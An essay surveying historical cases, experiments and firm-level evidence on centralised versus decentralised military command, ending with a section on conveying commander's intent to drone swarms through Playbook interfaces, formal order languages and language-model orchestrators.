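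Ukraine announced in February 2025 that it would reorganize its forces into corps. The 1st Corps of the National Guard later went to the Dobropillia area, where Russian troops were trying to infiltrate. An analyst told the Kyiv Independent that the corps coordinated all the Ukrainian units there and steadied the front. More central coordination seems to have helped, but the corps had been built around a strong brigade, so good soldiers may explain part of the result.

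By July 2026, when Mykhailo Drapatyi replaced Syrskyi, most of the other corps were still disjointed and short of resources, according to Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making*. Some large assault units reported directly to Syrskyi and often acted independently of the corps around them. Syrskyi had a reputation for micromanaging tactics and dismissing brigade commanders over mistakes. Ukraine thus combined heavy control from the top with poor coordination between neighbouring units, which a single scale from centralised to decentralised can't describe.

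Command style is also a poor predictor of the war's course. In May 2026, with Syrskyi still in charge, Russian gains were close to zero. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine had regained an overall advantage in drones.

### Comparing whole armies

Historians can partly avoid hand-picking battles by comparing whole armies over longer periods. Van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) covers wars from antiquity to Vietnam, including the campaigns of Napoleon and the elder Moltke, the British on the Somme, and the Israelis in 1967 and 1973. He concluded that no technology had ever given commanders certainty, and that armies did best when they gave subordinates considerable latitude instead of trying to control everything from the top. His sample is broad, but he chose famous campaigns and knew how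 each had ended.

The Somme shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of command. On 1 July 1916 the British army followed elaborate plans and suffered more than 57,000 casualties, most of them for no gain. Yet at the southern end of its line, divisions in the same army reached their objectives around Montauban. They had more effective artillery support, including French guns, and faced weaker defences.

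Martin Samuels's *Command or Control?* (1995) compares the British and German armies between 1888 and 1918. Samuels argued that German officers expected battle to be chaotic and therefore decentralised command, whereas British officers thought careful planning could impose order on it. He also described a British habit he called umpiring, in which superiors left subordinates alone without giving them a clear purpose or coordinating their work. Umpiring can look like mission command, but a subordinate who is trusted without sharing a purpose with his superior can be as badly off as one given a detailed order.

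One of his main examples is the German offensive of March 1918. The British had copied the German system of defence in depth, which relies on junior commanders to counter-attack, but kept too many troops near the front. They lost about 21,000 prisoners on the first day. Thick fog and superior German numbers also contributed to the losses. Eight months later Germany had lost the war to a British army whose commanders had learned to vary how much they delegated. Judging command style by victory therefore gives a different result for March than for November.

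In *Transforming Command* (2011), Eitan Shamir studied how the American, British and Israeli armies tried to adopt mission command. He found that each adopted it only in part and changed it to suit its own culture. The Americans combined it with a managerial tradition of measurement and planning. The Israelis had practised something like it before they had a doctrine for it, then lost some of the habit during years of policing occupied territory, where a soldier's small mistake could become a political crisis. Because an army can adopt a method thoroughly and still lose, Shamir's study explains adoption better than it explains results.

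More recent researchers closely study how officers apply doctrine. *De fantasilösas sista tillflykt*, an article in Swedish, reports that these researchers criticise the older literature for sweeping arguments with weak empirical support. The criticism is fair, but findings from a close study of one headquarters are harder to generalise.

### Command as teamwork

King mainly argues that mission command has changed. In the wars of the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, a local commander could act almost alone, because he usually directed only his own troops in a small action and was often out of radio contact. Now even a junior commander may have to combine ground troops, aircraft, ships and information operations. His decisions affect so many others that he has to coordinate them with neighbouring and higher units. King concludes that command has become collective and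 professional, and that officers have to plan and rehearse initiative before they use it.

One of King's examples is James Mattis, who led the US 1st Marine Division into Iraq in 2003. Before the invasion, Mattis had his officers walk through the division's movements on a huge model of the terrain, wearing coloured jerseys to show which units they represented. Each could see where the others would be and where they might collide. American and British staffs also use what King calls decision point tactics. They work out beforehand which choices a commander may face, so that he can decide faster. At the river, the staff might have listed the loss of the bridge as a decision point, and agreed who would look for another crossing and who would redirect the engineers.

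This means that much of what people admire in someone who takes the initiative alone comes from preparation, and that planning and initiative are less opposed than they seem. But a rehearsal, like any conditional plan, covers only the surprises the staff anticipate.

King also argues that both the Germans and the Allies delegated in the Second World War, but at different levels. German divisions and corps had more latitude than their opponents and often won individual engagements. In July 1944 the German commander Kurt Meyer was amazed to see a Canadian division south of Caen stop and wait for air and artillery support when the way ahead was open. But the Allies massed their artillery under armies and army groups, and gave commanders at that level more freedom. The Allies did better in campaigns that depended on concentrating very large forces. An army can therefore be centralised at one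 level and decentralised at another, so a comparison has to specify the level.

German fighting power also came from the Wehrmacht's size, the weapons that an industrial economy supplied, the fanaticism of many of its soldiers, and its execution of an estimated 15,000 of its own men. An army that copied only its way of giving orders would copy a small part of what made it formidable.

In *Collective Command*, Klitmøller and Obling (2021) question King's claim of a radical shift from individual to collective command. They want researchers to study what people in particular headquarters do, including their conflicts and power struggles, and they warn against wishful thinking about the future. Their objection has some force, since earlier generals such as Moltke also relied on staffs, and officers can rehearse together without sharing the decision.

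Sjøgren (2022), a Danish officer who studies NATO headquarters, found that a staff left to itself tends to become mechanical, following procedures in pursuit of control and optimisation. He regards command as a separate function, needed to make the key decisions and use doctrine creatively. This supports Pigeau and McCann more than King, because it implies that teamwork can produce a lot of coordination without much thought. *Entering the war machine* (Sjøgren, 2025) describes a multinational headquarters that concentrated on processing work, or "feeding the beast", at the expense of creative thinking.

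### Mission command in an alliance

NATO commanders face a harder version of the problem because their subordinates come from different armies. In 2022 the alliance raised mission command from an important part of its approach to its overarching philosophy of command. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about what happened in practice. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the means that researchers consider effective for establishing mission command within a single country. For example, member states control officers' education, so a NATO commander can't assume that all their staff have learned the same doctrine or understand it the same way.

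Mission command can be difficult even within a single national army. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers, who share a language and a school system, and described practising mission command as far from straightforward.

An officer writing in War on the Rocks thinks NATO should aim lower because, in his experience of teaching the doctrine, ideas such as mission command vary too much between countries and periods for an alliance to standardise them. Sjøgren and Nilsson are more hopeful. They recommend that commanders have their staffs read and discuss the doctrine, organise training in which officers can take sensible risks, and use simple language. They interviewed senior leaders about what they see as the obstacles, but didn't test whether these remedies improve an operation. The advice about language is probably the easiest to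 follow. Shattuck found officers in a single army who disagreed about the meaning of "delay", and such disagreements may be more common across NATO's 32 members.

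## Experiments on centralised and decentralised teams

In simulated operations, researchers can control who on a team has the authority to decide, and they can run the same scenario many times without risking lives. A historian can't make a similar comparison by giving half of an army's brigades detailed orders and the other half a statement of intent. The drawback of the experiments is that participants are usually moving symbols around a screen for a few hours.

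### Teams that depend on one another

Research on single teams has mostly found that decentralisation helps. A brigade, however, consists of many teams whose actions affect one another, which researchers call a multiteam system. *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems* (Lanaj, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2013) examines how decentralised planning affected the performance of 210 such systems of US Air Force officers, each with three specialised six-person teams.

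Under decentralised planning, teams took more initiative and aimed higher, both of which raised the performance of the whole system. But they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate, and the resulting losses were larger than the gains.

An invented example shows how initiative can help a team and hurt the system. Suppose a team tries a move with an even chance of gaining 10 points. If the move fails, the team loses 6 points, and so does each of the two teams that were relying on it. On average, the team gains 2 points by trying, but the system loses 4. Officers who cared about the total would hold back if they knew these figures, but they might go ahead if they didn't know how much the other teams would lose from a failure. Agreeing on a purpose therefore wouldn't be enough to stop them.

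The participants were serving officers and their teams depended on one another, so this experiment resembles a brigade more closely than most experiments do. Still, an established brigade has had more time to learn what its units will do, which should reduce coordination failures. People may also take more risks when they stand to lose points rather than soldiers' lives.

More hierarchy might not have helped these systems, because hierarchy can itself damage coordination. *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems* (Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on 76 multiteam systems, some more hierarchical than others, over three rounds of work. Hierarchy left people less mentally drained, which helped the systems learn, but it weakened coordination between teams, which made learning harder. The relief from mental strain also faded over the three rounds, so the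 main benefit of hierarchy came early.

These two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because one looked at who plans and how well the system performs, and the other at how hierarchical the system is and how well it learns. Teams may fail to coordinate because nobody has planned how their work fits together, or because a central team has taken over the planning and the other teams have stopped talking to each other. In the model of a firm with two divisions, managers who talked directly could sometimes do better than a headquarters, but abolishing the headquarters would not by itself make them talk.

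A central team can also help other teams to coordinate without making their decisions. De Vries, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2016), in *Managing Coordination in Multiteam Systems*, studied 236 multiteam systems of 14 people each at the US Air Force's Squadron Officer College. Every system had an integration team responsible for the whole system. Generalists, who had experience of several functions and so understood what other teams needed, helped when the integration team worked closely with the specialised teams. Without that contact, a system of generalists risked neglecting difficult specialised work.

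The integration team had neither the time nor the expertise to do the other teams' jobs, but it could see the whole operation and tell them what was needed elsewhere. At the river, a brigade staff in this role would tell the captain that engineers were on their way to the old bridge, and he could then decide what to do about the ford.

Across 54 studies of 13,914 ordinary teams, hierarchy had a small negative correlation with performance (−0.08), apparently because it encouraged conflict. The harm was greater when membership was unstable or members had different skills, and both are common in combat units. The results also depend on the kind of hierarchy. In 75 teams from various industries, a clear line of influence, where A influences B and B influences C but not the other way round, was associated with less conflict and better performance. Concentrating influence in a few people was associated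 with worse performance, particularly on complex tasks. An army can have a clear chain of command and still leave most decisions to captains.

### The first hour

How directive and empowering leaders compare also depends on when researchers measure them. In one laboratory experiment, 60 teams of five played ten rounds of a simulated operation. The researchers randomly assigned each team a leadership style, chose the member most comfortable with that style as leader, and trained them for half an hour. Directive leaders made a plan and told the others to carry it out, while empowering leaders involved the others in setting goals and planning.

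Players had to find targets and threats hidden on a grid. Their intelligence sensors worked properly only in certain areas, which the players had to discover by trial and error. Strike aircraft sent to the northern half needed a tanker in the same square, or they would run out of fuel.

In the first five rounds, teams with directive leaders averaged 7.3 points and teams with empowering leaders averaged −3.5. The difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen team with a directive leader would outscore one with an empowering leader about two times in three. Teams with empowering leaders then improved faster, as they learned where their sensors worked and coordinated more missions with tankers. By the end of the ten rounds, which took a little over an hour, neither group was significantly ahead.

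Halfway through the game, the results favoured directive leadership, but the final scores alone suggested that leadership style made no difference. Earlier studies may have disagreed because they measured performance at different points.

The researchers recommended directive leadership for emergencies and short-lived teams, and empowering leadership for teams that have time to develop. They also warned leaders not to start out directive and loosen control later, because the empowered teams seemed to learn the most during their poor early rounds. That warning goes beyond their evidence, since no team in the experiment changed leadership style.

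The poor early rounds give an army another reason to practise initiative in peacetime, when mistakes do little harm. But direction is probably more valuable in an army than it was in the experiment, because the experiment's leaders were new and had no special expertise, whereas a brigade commander has usually run large operations before.

*Directive versus empowering leadership* describes a field experiment on work units in the United Arab Emirates, whose customers rated them. Both styles helped the units do their core tasks better, but only empowering leadership made units more proactive overall. Directive leadership also increased proactivity in units that were highly satisfied with their leaders. A captain who thinks well of his commander may therefore use his initiative even under fairly detailed orders. Serving customers is very different from fighting, but the people in this experiment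 had real jobs and bosses, unlike most laboratory teams.

### Access to the facts

David Alberts and Richard Hayes were researchers in the US Defense Department's command and control programme. In *Power to the Edge* (2003), they argued that armies should give far more information and authority to the people at the edge of the organisation, who deal directly with the outside world. The programme then sponsored ELICIT, an online game used to compare "edge" organisations with hierarchies.

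In the standard version, 17 players try to work out the who, what, where and when of a fictional terrorist attack. Each player receives four of 68 facts, so they have to share. The hierarchy has an overall coordinator and four teams, each with a leader and three members. Each team works on one of the four questions, and its members can open only their own team's web page. The edge group has no appointed leaders, and all its players can open every page.

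The early results tended to favour edge groups, which spread the facts more widely. However, many of these experiments were small. Each group counts as one case, so even 170 players provide only ten cases, five for each form of organisation.

The game also changes authority and access to information together, since players in the edge group have no superiors and can see more pages. Barring players from other teams' pages would slow them down even if nobody had authority over anybody else. The results therefore support sharing information more strongly than they support distributing decisions. One player's guess also doesn't use up another's fuel or block his bridge, so the game leaves out many of the coordination losses that Lanaj and colleagues found, and it models an intelligence section better than a brigade crossing a river.

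Integrating staff more closely isn't always an improvement. In *Maritime Operations Centers with Integrated and Isolated Planning Teams*, Hutchins, Kemple and colleagues (2010) describe an earlier experiment on a simulated naval headquarters, where one cell ran current operations and another planned future ones. Some teams had a separate intelligence cell, while others had intelligence staff embedded in both the operations and planning cells.

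Teams with the separate cell produced more effective plans for future operations, and observers rated their coordination higher. But teams with embedded staff felt more cohesive and thought they worked together more efficiently. A navy that relied on its officers' opinions could easily have chosen the less effective arrangement. The researchers thought the separate cell did well because it and the current operations cell could work in parallel on different areas. The task was highly structured and repetitive, so embedded staff might be more useful when the situation keeps changing.

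### Evidence from firms

Firms provide evidence over years, with real money at stake. In *The Organization of Firms across Countries* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen measured how much freedom headquarters gave plant managers over investment, hiring, production and sales at almost 4,000 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia. Firms with headquarters in high-trust regions decentralised significantly more.

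People in high-trust regions may differ in many other ways, so the economists also compared plants within multinational companies. A company gave a foreign plant more freedom when there was more trust between the company's home country and the plant's. The economists also found some evidence that trust raises productivity by letting efficient firms grow, since a chief executive who makes every decision can only run a company up to a certain size.

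This is good evidence that trust encourages delegation, and relevant to NATO, where a commander may find it easier to give latitude to some countries' contingents than to others. It is much weaker evidence that delegation wins battles. A firm can also watch a plant's sales for years before giving its manager more authority, while a brigade commander may have received a company only that afternoon.

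In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), Philippe Aghion, Bloom, Brian Lucking, Sadun and Van Reenen set out two plausible predictions about how firms fare in a crisis. Local knowledge may be more valuable when conditions change quickly, which favours decentralised firms. But a crisis may also require painful choices that local managers would avoid, such as closing a plant, which favours central control.

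Economists used data on firms in ten countries and official data from the United States. In the industries that the recession after 2008 hit hardest, firms that had delegated more to plant managers before the crisis did better than centralised ones. Because the researchers measured decentralisation before the recession, the recession can't have caused it. But nobody assigned firms their structure at random, so firms that delegate may also be better run in other respects. The economists tested several alternatives and still favoured local knowledge as the explanation, but they also thought decentralisation would be the wrong choice in many environments.

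A recession resembles a long campaign in which conditions change differently in each sector. It is less like a river crossing, because one plant's bad decision rarely stops another from working that night. Unlike an enemy, a recession also doesn't deliberately target a firm's weak points. The successful firms were already decentralised when the crisis began, so their success doesn't show that a centralised firm should have changed its structure halfway through.

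### Varying the degree of control

The U.S. Marine Corps wrote in its 1996 manual *Command and Control*, "No commander will rely entirely on either purely detailed or purely mission methods." It advised commanders to consider the task, the enemy and, perhaps above all, the qualities of their own people.

Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, quote this approvingly. They think the U.S. Army made a mistake when it turned one way of commanding into a philosophy of command, because an army that starts by assuming it should decentralise as far as possible has prejudged how far to decentralise, a question its officers need to ask. They also doubt the usual appeal to history. A Macedonian phalanx depended on its formation, which independent decisions would have ruined, and George Custer made quick but poor decisions at the Little Bighorn.

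Their alternative, "flexive command", gives each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time. They distinguish situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, from situational understanding, which is knowing why it is happening and what to do about it. Sensors are making awareness easier to get, but understanding remains rare, and the person who has it may be a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

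Hill and Niemi list factors that should move control up or down. The river examples in the table are illustrations.

| Factor | Moves control | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic risk | Up | The village on the far bank is under a truce |
| Problem complexity | Up | Only engineers can say whether the bridge is repairable |
| High cost of learning | Up | A failed crossing would lose vehicles and soldiers |
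| Few operations | Up | The brigade is running only this crossing |
| Need to adapt | Down | The plan assumed a bridge that no longer exists |
| Fast decisions | Down | The ford may not stay unguarded for long |
| Situational complexity | Down | Nobody can report everything about the mud |
| Poor communications | Down | The radio is dead |
| Many operations | Down | Several other companies also need decisions |

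The two kinds of complexity can call for different people to decide. A technically difficult problem may need experts the unit doesn't have, just as the Apollo 13 crew needed engineers on the ground to help them build an air filter. When a situation is full of details that are hard to transmit, the person who is there is better placed to decide. At the river, the engineers should judge the broken bridge and the captain should judge the mud, although both are deciding where the brigade will cross.

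Hill and Niemi's list of factors, like the U.S. Army's, has no weights, and they acknowledge that they offer more questions than answers. Their rule also requires someone to know who understands the situation best. A brigade commander who has never thought about mud won't realise that the captain knows something important, and may sincerely conclude that the staff understand the situation better.

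When nobody understands the situation well, a commander can tighten control to get coordinated action, or loosen it to get a greater variety of attempts. Suppose five patrols are looking for a ford and each has a 20 percent chance of finding one. If they search independently in different places, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. If headquarters sends all five to the same place, the chance remains 20 percent, because either all of them will find a ford there or none will. Once a patrol has found a ford, variety is no longer useful, and the brigade needs a single plan for using the ford.

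### Back and forth

A commander who follows that example first loosens control and then tightens it. In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lythgoe (2020) argues that commanders should loosen and tighten control continually. He rejects what he calls hyper-decentralised command, which decentralises as far as possible in every situation. He also objects to the U.S. Army's advice to balance control and freedom, because he finds it too static and because in practice it often leads to too much control.

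One of his examples is Guderian's crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in 1940. The corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing at length, and one of its divisions issued a detailed schedule for artillery and air support. When the crossing only partly succeeded, the division's commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on into the night without orders. His advance left infantry in a narrow, exposed wedge without tanks. The next morning Guderian learned that French tanks were gathering, and raced back to get his own tanks across the river. They narrowly beat the French to an important ridge. Kirchner's initiative worked because of the planning before it and the central coordination after it.

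Israel's campaign in Sinai in 1967 also combined different degrees of control. Israel Tal's division improvised as it advanced along the coast, until little of its original plan was left, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Both divisions succeeded. Lythgoe credits their commanders with suiting their methods to the task, but he chose both campaigns knowing how they had ended.

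Lythgoe's most interesting argument is that shared intent weakens over time. A commander and his subordinates agree about what to do based on how they expect the battle to unfold, and events gradually make those expectations wrong. If the expectations lose a fifth of their remaining accuracy every hour, about half is left after three hours and a quarter after six. Researchers could test this by asking a commander and a captain the same "what if" question at intervals during an exercise and checking whether their answers increasingly differ.

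He therefore proposes a repeating cycle. The commander imposes the least control that will keep units working together, and gives his intent and orders in person where possible. Subordinates then use their initiative and report what they have done, and the commander coordinates them again. An attack through a minefield might need strict control at first, but the commander should relax it as soon as units are through.

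He also separates risk from uncertainty. If a counter-attack would probably destroy a unit that goes beyond a certain hill, the commander should set a limit. If the commander doesn't know what is beyond the hill, he should leave the unit freer to react, although many commanders do the opposite. This advice works less well when a mistake could be catastrophic. A commander who doesn't know whether the far bank is mined has good reason to stop everyone until he finds out.

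### Tightening control in a crisis

Proposals to vary control assume that people can switch between ways of working. Hollenbeck, Ellis and colleagues (2011), in *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, tested this with 93 four-person teams in a command and control simulation. Some teams switched from a decentralised structure to a centralised one, and others switched the opposite way. The teams that centralised found the change harder.

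The teams that had centralised after working independently became less adaptable but no more efficient, although researchers usually expect centralised teams to be more efficient as well as less adaptable. Most comparisons of command structures use teams that have only worked in one structure. Such comparisons may show that centralised teams are better at some task, but they can't show what will happen if a commander centralises a decentralised team.

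Suppose that companies organising themselves get 30 vehicles an hour across the river. A practised brigade with a central timetable would manage 40, but this brigade hasn't practised, so it manages only 20 an hour for the first two hours after headquarters takes over, and 40 after that. Taking control therefore breaks even after four hours. It gets 80 vehicles across instead of 90 if dawn is three hours away, and 200 instead of 180 if dawn is six hours away. These figures may be optimistic about central control, because they assume that the brigade eventually becomes as efficient as a practised one.

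A commander who normally delegates but plans to take over in a crisis should therefore practise taking over. Everyone needs to know which decisions will move up, who will make them, and what reports headquarters will need. If he can see the crisis coming, he should tighten control beforehand, while mistakes still do little harm. He might also take over only the decisions that affect everyone, such as the order of crossing, and leave the captains to run their own companies.

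Stewart, the Canadian defence scientist who criticised Shattuck's method, had predicted the opposite asymmetry in 2006. He argued that decentralised forces have more "elasticity". They build up a large reserve of implicit intent, and can centralise for a while to manage a risk. A force trained for central control lacks this reserve, so it can't suddenly decentralise when communications fail. His argument was theoretical and he presented no experiment.

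Timescale probably explains part of the difference. A laboratory team can loosen its structure quickly because its members need only basic training in a simple game. An army needs years to educate captains who make sound decisions, and those captains may then find it hard to give up habits of independence within an hour. Stewart expected any force to come under stress when it departed from its usual way of working, and wanted armies to define in advance when centralisation should start and stop.

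The experiment by Hollenbeck and colleagues used small teams, so it does not measure how a brigade would behave. Soldiers are more used to obeying orders than most people, which might make tightening control easier for them. But a brigade has many more habits to change than a team of four, and its headquarters may not have enough staff to make the decisions it normally delegates.

### Tight information, loose decisions

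One way to avoid a difficult switch is to settle beforehand which decisions will stay at the top. Galey, the US Air Force major who wants his service to plan for jammed communications, proposed in 2026 that it share information tightly and distribute decisions loosely. He borrows "tightly" and "loosely" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in complex systems. In a tightly coupled system, each step depends closely on the last and there is little slack, so a small disruption can spread.

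A crossing timetable shows the effect of coupling. Suppose forty companies cross one after another and the first is ten minutes late. With no slack, all forty will be late. With two spare minutes after each company, the sixth will be on time again. But this slack adds 78 minutes to the whole crossing, so a commander has to decide whether the crossing can take that much longer.

Galey applies this idea to permission. If every unit needs approval from one headquarters, any delay there holds up all of them, whereas units that share a picture of the operation and already have authority to act can continue. He argues that headquarters often assume they must decide about something because they can see it. In the Normandy campaign of 1944, Allied air commanders planned centrally, but once operations began, local commanders redirected fighter-bombers without asking for approval each time.

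The experiments give his proposal some support. ELICIT suggests that wide access to facts is useful, and the integration teams that de Vries and colleagues studied helped by passing on a view of the whole operation. Sharing information should also prevent some collisions between units. It is less clear that it would prevent the excessive risks that decentralised planners took in the 210 Air Force systems, because knowing where everyone is doesn't necessarily show planners what everyone would lose if a gamble failed.

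Galey also expects that people who share information and intent will reach compatible decisions. But Shattuck's company commanders had the same reports as their battalion commanders and still mostly made different decisions. Sharing everything also takes attention, and the experiment by Matusik and colleagues showed that hierarchy can save it.

Researchers could test the proposal with a game in which teams compete for scarce vehicles and can get in each other's way. They would vary access to information independently of authority to make decisions, which would require four kinds of group. The most useful comparison would be between the two kinds in which everyone sees the whole operation, where a single commander decides in one and each team decides for itself in the other. A headquarters with live video faces much the same choice between deciding for its teams and letting them decide.

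## Giving intent to machines

Suppose one of the brigade's teams is twelve small drones with a single operator. Designers have built both views of command into software for this kind of job. In a control design, the operator draws each drone's route, points its camera and approves every change. In an intent design, the operator states the aim and the limits, lists the events the drones must report, and leaves the flying to the software.

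Approving each step takes more of the operator's time as the number of drones grows. If every drone needs a decision every five minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds, twelve drones use up 48 minutes of every hour. With fifteen, the operator has no time for anything else. A design based on intent removes most of this work, but the operator then has to be sure that the software has the right aim.

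### The bridge order for twelve drones

The drones fly ahead of the captain's company. They are to watch the bridge and mark its approaches with infrared beacons so the brigade's drivers can find it in the dark. An operator might enter the order like this.

| Part of the order | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Get as many vehicles as possible across the river by 6 a.m. by finding, watching and marking a crossing |
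| Hard constraints | Never go east of the track; always keep enough battery to return |
| Preferences | Use the planned bridge if possible; stay hidden; save power |
| Reporting triggers | The bridge is unusable; another crossing looks possible; people are on the far bank; no permitted plan is left |

At ten o'clock the first drone arrives, and its camera shows a gap where the bridge should be. In a control design, the software has lists of positions and beacon locations. Unless a programmer included a check for a missing bridge, the drones will still mark the route to it. With such a check, they hover and request instructions from the operator. If the link is down, they hover until their batteries run low and then fly home.

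In an intent design, the planning software finds that every plan using the bridge now fails and sends the first report. It then searches for other plans that serve the objective, throws out any that break a hard constraint and scores the rest. Staying at the ruin gets no vehicles across. The ford could take 240 by dawn, and the software estimates a 60 percent chance that it is passable, which gives an expected 144. An undamaged railway bridge could take all 900 vehicles, but it lies east of the track, so the software never scores it. The software sends half the drones to inspect the ford, keeps the others watching the old site, and sends the operator a second report.

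It matters whether the operator enters the track as a constraint or a preference. Suppose it had been a preference, with a penalty equal to losing 500 vehicles. The railway bridge would then score 400 and beat the ford, and the drones would mark a route into friendly artillery fire. The software will accept a penalty whenever the gain is large enough. But with a hard constraint, if the artillery changed its plans at nine o'clock and nobody updated the order, the software would still rule out the best crossing on the river.

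The drones have no more information than the captain had about engineers on their way with pontoons, which is a good reason to have them report a possible crossing before anyone moves the brigade. The order should also cover what happens if nobody answers. The operator might let the drones mark the ford without permission but not redirect vehicles, because someone can switch the beacons off again.

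### Calling a play

The four parts of the order resemble a list by Christopher Miller, an American researcher who designs ways for people to direct automation. In *Delegation Architectures*, he describes five ways to delegate: give the machine a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to achieve, or a set of priorities. For the first four, the machine must comply if it can and report if it can't. A machine given a goal may use any available means, but one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome. Drones given only the plan "mark the bridge" therefore may not look for a ford.

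Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed these ideas into an interface called Playbook, named after the book of moves that a sports team practises. A coach calls a play by a short name, and the players fill in the details because they know what the name means. Playbook replaces that knowledge with a stored model of tasks and their parts, which the operator and the software both use.

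In one prototype for planning attacks by combat drones, the operator could choose "airfield denial", which the stored model specified as involving flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator then had to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and could tell the software to finish the plan. An operator who wanted more control could go down through the layers and choose, for example, whether the aircraft flew in formation. A workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections. If the target was too far away for the fuel on board, the software reported that no plan would work.

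Playbook therefore lets an operator move between loose and tight control from one task to the next, much as Hill and Niemi want commanders to do. Whether it conveys intent is less clear. Miller's prototypes handled plans and things to achieve, and he thought that handling goals would require changes to the stored model. "Airfield denial" names an activity, so if the enemy's aircraft had all left the airfield, the software would still produce a good plan for attacking it. A separate system of Miller's did handle priorities. It divided radio capacity on a battlefield by adding and subtracting points for each option according to which of the commander's rules it satisfied.

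Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version of Playbook in a simulated game of capture the flag. Each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. The interface raised the success rate and shortened the games when opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. Participants did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although this slightly increased their workload. They did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when supervising four robots, but not when supervising eight, which is a problem for a method meant to let one person supervise many machines.

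Miller helped run that study, and Parasuraman was also one of the researchers who later called the evidence small. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) described the game as a relatively simple task that had only partly validated the idea. They named unbalanced workload and slow switching between tasks as possible drawbacks, and wanted tests in realistic military scenarios.

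In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding simulation for NASA. Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players without military experience, shared three or five drones. They had to attack important targets, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. Playbook offered three plays, one each for watching a place, searching a route and preparing an attack.

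| Measure | Manual control | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Time to attack a target in the city | 65 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 55% |
| Overall score | 62% | 66% |

The difference in overall score was not statistically significant, but the score left out speed, Playbook's biggest advantage. A third condition, with aids that helped participants manage the cameras, scored only 48 percent. Fern and colleagues attribute Playbook's benefits to plays that matched the participants' tasks, and warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit a changing situation. None of the three plays would have found a ford, for example. The researchers also suspect that the automation narrowed participants' attention, which would explain the unanswered messages. At the river, an unanswered message might be the news that the village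 on the far bank is under a truce.

### Orders that software can check

Since about 2000, armies have also tried to write whole orders in a form that software can read. Battle Management Language breaks each task into who, what, when, where and why. Its successor, C2SIM, a standard published in 2020, lets headquarters systems, simulations and robots exchange orders and reports. Who, what, when and where are fairly easy to encode. "Why" usually becomes a link to another task. For example, a company holds a bridge to enable its brigade's crossing. This is a limited version of intent, but it is useful because software can flag a task as pointless if it can no longer enable the one it is linked to.

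Robotics researchers often use temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with exact meanings for words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The drones' order could require that no drone is ever east of the track, at least one is always watching the crossing, and the beacons are eventually in place before midnight. Software can then check whether a plan satisfies every requirement, and whether any plan could do so.

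Suppose each drone can hover for 30 minutes and then needs 90 minutes to recharge. Each can keep watch for a quarter of the time, so a continuous watch takes four drones, ignoring the flight to and from the charger. If the operator assigns three, the software can report before dusk that the order is impossible, while a captain given a similar order might not discover the problem until the middle of the night.

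Such a proof depends on accurate inputs. The software can guarantee that no planned route crosses the track on its map, but the map may be wrong, or an enemy may be jamming the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position. Formal languages are also laborious to write, and an officer who has to learn temporal logic before directing a drone will probably go back to drawing routes.

### Plain language

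Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a way round this problem because they can turn ordinary sentences into plans. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered prizes of up to $100 million for "orchestrator" software that would translate a commander's intent into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wanted people to command machines in plain language that "expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Those four items are close to Miller's list. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one.

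On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had moved forward. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports an official's claim that the new capabilities reduce operators' workload. Evaluators tested the entries live, but according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the Pentagon will publish the results only when the competition ends, so there is no way to judge the claim until then. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* notes that true military swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

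Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders (DroneDJ, 2026). Even with this limit, an order can lose its purpose in translation. If the software turns "hold the bridge so that the brigade can cross" into coordinates and a time, it drops the purpose that would have led the drones to the ford.

#### Trials in simulation

The published trials are much smaller than the Pentagon's plans. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on flying ten simulated drones from plain-language instructions, with nobody stepping in during the flight. The models read each drone's position and battery, issued commands, checked the results and decided what to do next. If a model stalled or tried to finish with drones still in the air, a separate program prompted it to look again. Each model tried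 each mission ten times.

| Mission | Best model | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% (GLM 4.7) | 20% |
| Form a star without collisions | 60% (GPT-5.2) | 60% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% (GLM 4.7) | 40% |

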